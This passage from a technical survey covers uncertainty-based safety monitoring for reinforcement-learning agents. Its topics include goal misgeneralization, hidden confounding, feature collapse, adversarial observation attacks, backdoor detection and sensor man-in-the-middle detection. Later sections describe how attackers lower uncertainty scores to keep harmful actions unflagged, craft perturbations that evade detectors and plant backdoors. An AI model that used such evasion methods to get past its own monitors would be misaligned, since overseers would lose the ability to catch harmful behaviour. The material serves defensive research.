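- **The labels.** Whether a positive case means a changed environment, a drop in performance or actual harm, and what share of cases are positive.
- **The test conditions.** The strength of each fault, how the researchers chose it, and any faults they excluded.
- **The number of separately trained agents.** Error margins should treat each agent as one observation, because steps from the same agent are not independent.
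- **When the score is available.** Before the action, or only after the next state.
- **AUROC and AUPRC for each fault and strength.** These should use clean runs at the same time steps, with the AUROC on fault-free runs alongside.
- **The threshold.** The rule that set it, and the resulting false alarms per step and per run on new ordinary runs.
- **Delay.** The median among flagged runs and, separately, the share of runs that were never flagged or were flagged too late for the fallback to help.
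- **Coverage with interval width, and calibration error with the number of failures in each group,** if the model outputs intervals or probabilities.
- **Outcomes with the response off and on, from the same seeds.** Harm prevented, harm caused, tasks completed, timeouts and the share of steps overridden.
- **Computing time per decision,** on the hardware that the agent will use.

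## Confident mistakes and deliberate attacks

An agent can be certain even when it steers into a car beside it, because its training included that crash. Agents can also be certain in situations their training did not cover. An agent may have learned the wrong goal, its sensors may miss the one fact that matters, or its network may treat a new situation as familiar. An attacker can also alter what the agent observes or target the uncertainty score itself.

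### The right skills and the wrong goal

In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only during training. The best-known example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent jumps past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. In training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin is elsewhere, the trained agent usually ignores it and runs to the end. The obstacles and monsters are the same as before, so the agent is unlikely to be uncertain about how to move.

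In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether uncertainty scores could make such an agent ask for help in time. They trained a second agent, the expert, on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 such levels. Whenever its uncertainty score crossed a threshold, the expert chose the action for that step.

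Five of the scores came from the agent's action probabilities, such as their entropy or the probability of the most likely action. Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds at percentiles of the scores in ordinary levels. A threshold that flagged a given percentage of steps in those levels, such as 20%, flagged very nearly the same percentage after the coin had moved. Overall, the agent was about as certain as it had been in training.

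Two more scores came from Deep SVDD, a network that learns to place familiar inputs close to a central point, so distance from that point measures novelty. One score used the game image, and the other used the agent's internal features, the numbers in the second-to-last layer of its network.

Asking for help always beat playing alone. The action-based scores prompted most requests at the right-hand wall, after the agent had passed the coin, and rarely when the coin came into view. Asking at random did clearly better for the same amount of help, probably because random requests also come early in the level. If the coin is 30 steps away, an agent that asks on a random 10% of steps gets help about three times before reaching it. Deep SVDD on internal features did about as well as random asking, and its requests had no visible link to the coin. Deep SVDD on images barely beat the action-based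 scores, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels.

To measure the room for improvement, Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies to decide when to ask the expert. They trained these on the altered levels themselves, with the expert available, which a designer normally could not do because they would not know the new conditions in advance.

| Input to the decision | Steps with a request, coin present | Steps with a request, coin absent |
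|---|---|---|
| Game image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

Both policies far outperformed every other method. The one that used images asked for help only when the coin was present, while the one that used internal features asked near ledges, where the coin often lay, whether or not it was there. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin, since the agent could earn its full reward in training by running right. The evidence is indirect, because a policy can ignore information that its input contains. Training a separate network to predict the coin's position from the features would test this more directly.

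Agents also behave consistently in other new settings. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes in a maze, then had each agent choose between two objects, using 276 different pairs. For each agent, they fitted one preference score per object on some of the pairs. These scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 90% of the remaining pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Brown and Young did not measure uncertainty, but an action-based uncertainty score may detect little in an agent with such stable preferences.

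### Asking for help on harder levels

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 23 methods and 19 environments in a benchmark called YRC-Bench, short for "yield and request control". An agent masters its training tasks alone, then faces different tasks with an expert available. The environments include grid mazes, simulated robot arms and video games. One of the games is CoinRun, but its test levels are harder versions of the training levels, and the coin isn't deliberately moved.

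Each step under the expert's control carries a penalty equal to a fraction $\alpha$ of the expert's average reward per step. If the expert averages 0.1 points per step and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the penalty is 0.05 points per step. The benchmark combines the results for several values of $\alpha$ into one number.

No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments, and asking at random, with a tuned probability, beat more elaborate methods in several. Scores based on action probabilities beat Deep SVDD in ten environments, although Deep SVDD on internal features had done better in the moved-coin test. This may be because an agent spreads its probability over several actions when it struggles with a harder level, but not when it runs confidently past a coin.

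Danesh and colleagues tuned the thresholds without the test tasks, using a deliberately weakened copy of the agent to imitate one that struggles. Tuning on the test conditions instead brought little improvement in most environments, with CoinRun one of two exceptions, so the thresholds were not the main problem. Replacing the scores with a policy trained on the test conditions brought large gains in ten environments. In 15 environments, such policies did better when their input included the raw observation than when it contained only the agent's features or action probabilities. This supports the CoinRun finding that the agent's internal state can lack the information needed to decide when to ask for help. However, the benchmark measures reward minus a penalty for using help, so it does not show whether requests came before or after a mistake.

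### Training cases that separate two goals

Correct reward or harm labels can reveal that an agent has learned the wrong goal if they come from situations where that goal and the intended one call for different actions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows why ordinary training may make too little use of such labels. In its example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of training mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average return can produce this policy.

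Their alternative trains on the mazes with the highest regret, the gap between the policy's return and the best possible return in that maze. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is not in the corner, so training concentrates on those mazes. They proved that a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum loses at most $\epsilon$ on any mixture of the mazes available in training. In grid-world tests, existing regret-based methods misgeneralized less than ordinary training but did not always find such a policy. The method also needs a simulator that can produce cases that expose the mistake and a reward that is correct in those cases.

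A little variety in training is sometimes enough to teach an agent the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that a CoinRun agent trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to reach coins anywhere. During deployment, a separate coin detector could raise an alarm as soon as the agent passed a coin, but the designer would need to know to monitor the coin.

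### Dangers that the sensors do not record

Two situations can look identical to an agent although only one is dangerous. Suppose an offline truck agent learns from a million recorded opportunities to overtake. The human drivers overtook half the time and never crashed. They could see ice on the road, but the sensors did not record it. At least two explanations fit these recordings perfectly:

| | World A | World B |
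|---|---|---|
| Icy roads | Never | Half the time |
| When drivers overtook | At random, half the time | Only on dry roads |
| Overtaking on ice | Did not arise | Would always cause a crash |
| Crashes if the agent always overtakes | 0% | 50% |

Overtaking gets a low novelty score because the data contain half a million successful examples of it. The members of an ensemble trained on those examples all predict that overtaking is safe. More recordings from the same drivers would not help, because both worlds would produce the same data.

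Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, call this third kind of uncertainty "delphic". Let $w$ range over the worlds that fit the data. The variance of a policy's estimated value is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Q) = \mathbb{E}_w\big[\text{aleatoric}_w + \text{epistemic}_w\big] + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_w\big(\mathbb{E}[Q\mid w]\big)}_{\text{delphic}}$$

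If a safe pass is worth 1 and a crash 0, always overtaking is worth 1 in World A and 0.5 in World B. If both worlds are equally plausible, the delphic variance is 0.0625, regardless of the number of recordings.

To estimate this term, Pace and colleagues train several models that each include a hidden variable and reproduce the recorded behaviour and returns. They calculate the variance of the models' values for the new policy and subtract a multiple of it from the agent's training targets. They report better policies on a simulated sepsis task and on health records, where doctors may have acted on unrecorded information. The estimate covers only the worlds that the models represent, so if every model learned World A, their values would be similar and the delphic score would be low.

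An agent that drove for itself would eventually discover the crashes, and the hidden ice would then count as aleatoric uncertainty. The agent could learn the average danger from harm labels, but it would need a new measurement, such as road temperature, to tell icy roads from dry ones. The robot arm with the opaque bottle had the same problem, and adding a touch sensor roughly halved its needless stops.

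### Different inputs with the same internal features

Sometimes the sensors record the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but the network discards it. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) calls this feature collapse: the network gives both kinds of input the same internal features, so a model that works from those features is confident about both. According to *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021), classification networks can drop much of their input if doing so improves their results on the training data.

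Suppose all traffic in the truck's training data travels in one direction, and the network's only feature is the distance to the next vehicle. A vehicle 200 metres ahead produces the feature 200 whether it is driving away from the truck or towards it, so any score computed from that feature is the same in both cases. Adding ensemble members that use the same feature doesn't make the scores differ, as happened with the shared layers in the walking-robot model. Fully separate networks can also agree if each has learned to ignore direction.

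The truck ensemble that Hoel and colleagues tested reacted strongly to oncoming traffic, possibly because each network's random prior depended on the whole state, including direction.

A common remedy is to require that distances between features stay roughly in proportion to distances between inputs:

$$L_1\lVert x-x'\rVert \le \lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert \le L_2\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

Here $h(x)$ is the feature vector for input $x$, and $L_1$ and $L_2$ are positive constants. If $L_1$ is 0.5, two inputs that are 2 units apart must have features at least 1 unit apart. In image tests, *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) found that the feature densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlapped without such a constraint but not with one.

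*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) attributes most of the benefit to residual connections, which carry information past a layer by adding its input to its output. Also training the network to reconstruct its input did not prevent collapse. Keeping every detail has a drawback too, because the network did worse on unfamiliar images when it had to encode colour, which was irrelevant to the task. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) offers a method for classifiers that needs no retraining.

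Scores based on features can still work well in reinforcement learning. In tests from *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), two methods that model the network's features directly detected unfamiliar inputs very well, while dropout and ensembles did poorly. The two methods depend on the features capturing whatever has changed in the input, and a designer cannot check this for every future situation.

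A physical check could use radar readings, without those features, to tell an oncoming car from one driving away. If the truck and an oncoming car both drive at 25 metres a second, the gap between them shrinks by 50 metres each second. The gap would stay the same if the car were driving away at the truck's speed. A simple calculation could detect this difference, but only after the vehicles had moved closer.

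### Observations that someone has altered

Small, deliberate changes to an observation can mislead a policy into choosing a harmful action. According to *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), changes designed to mislead one learning algorithm often mislead others. Members of an ensemble may therefore make the same mistake, in which case their agreement would not protect against the attack.

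Uncertainty often rises when an attacker tries only to change the decision. In *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025), the dropout uncertainty of a face-image classifier was stable on normal images and rose sharply on attacked ones. But higher average uncertainty on attacked images does not mean the score can identify the wrong answers.

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) used AUROC to measure how well uncertainty separates an image classifier's wrong answers from its right ones. The classifier had been trained on attacked images to make it more robust.

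| Images | Correct answers | AUROC of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 85.1% | 0.868 |
| Corrupted without an attacker | 76.1% | 0.851 |
| Attacked | 54.7% | 0.777 |

Under attack, the classifier made about three times as many errors, and its uncertainty score became worse at identifying them. Ordinary corruption affected the score much less. These results are for classifiers, whereas an agent's mistakes can also lead it into more unfamiliar states.

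*Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (2017) compared dropout with a detector that predicts the current image from earlier ones. The detector then compares the policy's action probabilities for the predicted and actual images, and a large difference suggests tampering. Detection improved when the image predictions were more accurate.

An attacker can defeat such checks by making the false images consistent with one another. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, found that realistic altered images got past the existing defences they tested and cut agents' rewards by more than half. They note that changes that fit the agent's earlier observations perfectly are hard to detect without access to the true state. A safety critic that received the same false image would not solve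 this problem, but a radar on a separate connection could detect a pedestrian missing from the camera image.

Some attacks don't alter the agent's observations. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), an opponent defeated the Go program KataGo with legal moves. In one game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. It later lost a large group of stones that it could have saved at any point until move 189. KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested that such programs misjudge groups of this shape, which are normally very rare. A human player could easily have saved the stones, so a separate check for groups in danger of capture might have caught the mistake.

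### Attackers who keep the score low

*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) distinguishes overconfidence attacks, which lower an uncertainty score, from underconfidence attacks, which raise it. An attacker who can lower the score can keep a harmful action from being flagged, so a flag that works well against attackers who ignore the score may still fail against those who target it.

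A defence can make attacks harder by requiring the attacker to deceive several components at once. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) combines a detector with a model that tries to restore the true observation. Attackers with full knowledge of both had to mislead the policy and the detector together. In some tests, the agent earned more reward against these attackers than against attackers who did not know about the defence.

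A more recent defence, *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026), deals with backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that someone has planted in a policy to appear only when a particular trigger occurs. PolicyGuard fits a Gaussian process to 20,000 episodes of normal behaviour and uses its variance to score each state-action pair in the context of the run so far. The Gaussian process needs complete runs as input, so PolicyGuard fills in the unknown future with endings from recorded normal runs. The score is the average of the middle half of the resulting variances.

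The average AUROC was 0.856 for triggers hidden in the images of three Atari games and 0.859 for triggers in an opponent's behaviour in four two-player games. Against a newer attack on the game Pong, PolicyGuard flagged 75% of affected steps and 10% of normal ones. It would therefore raise about 20 false alarms in a normal 200-step episode. If a trigger affected 1% of steps, only about 7% of flags would be correct.

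Guo and Huang also tested attackers who knew about the detector and tried to plant behaviour with a normal uncertainty score. In two games, the agent did not learn this behaviour when the attackers controlled up to 40% of the training data. Above that level the attack began to work, but the agent played worse without the trigger, and its uncertainty rose well above normal when the trigger appeared. This is encouraging evidence that harmful behaviour is hard to disguise as normal, but it covers only one attack strategy and only backdoors planted in training. It does not show that the score would stay reliable under small changes to observations during use.

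### Checking whether the feedback is genuine

An attacker who controls the sensor feedback can report a safe system while steering the real one towards failure. Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, prove when an agent can detect this from its own Q-values. After each step, the agent computes how far the result differs from its estimate:

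$$d = \hat Q(s,a) - r - \gamma\hat V(s')$$

where $\hat V(s')$ is the estimated value of the reported next state. The agent averages $d$ over many visits to each state-action pair and raises an alarm if any average is larger in size than $(1+\gamma)\bar\epsilon$, where $\bar\epsilon$ is an upper limit on the error in its Q-values.

Detection without false alarms is guaranteed in the long run only if

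$$\Phi_{\min} > 2(1+\gamma)\bar\epsilon$$

Here $\Phi_{\min}$ is the smallest error in expected value that the attacker's imitation makes across all state-action pairs. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\bar\epsilon = 1$, the alarm threshold is 1.9, and the imitation must be wrong by more than 3.8 for every pair. The agent therefore needs to know the system better than the attacker does. The theorem assumes a finite number of states and many repeated visits, so it offers no protection against a single false reading.

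A watermark can help detect an attacker who replays old sensor recordings. The agent adds small random variations to its commands and checks whether the sensor readings respond to them. Old recordings cannot contain the right response. Rani and Franceschetti note that an attacker with a complete model of the system is harder to catch, although private randomness can help against that attacker too.

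### Forcing needless fallbacks

An underconfidence attack uses the safety response to create danger. If an attacker can raise the truck's uncertainty score at will, the resulting flag may make the truck brake hard on a clear highway, where the agent's own policy would have been safe.

Researchers have studied attacks that raise the uncertainty score less than attacks that lower it. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* focuses on lowering the score. According to *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024), its authors' earlier work had examined raising it only in theory. The 2024 paper also describes two defences from other researchers, one that trains a classifier on attacked examples and one that adjusts its confidence scores afterwards.

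The harm from forced interventions depends on the fallback. The earlier example put the harm of an intervention at 7, including the risk that the fallback fails, and the harm of a failure at 1,000, so about 143 forced interventions would do as much damage as one failure. In a fleet, the harm also depends on spare capacity. *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes a system that removes distrusted robots from service, and warns that wrongly removing them can worsen performance, especially when the fleet has few robots to spare.

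Raising the threshold would reduce forced alarms but would also help an attacker who wants to hide danger. A threshold that follows recent scores has the same weakness, because a series of forced alarms would raise it. It may work better for the truck to slow gently when the score rises and brake hard only if a separate radar also detects an obstacle. An attacker would then have to deceive both sensors to force an emergency stop. However, the truck would stop later when the danger is real and the radar misses it.
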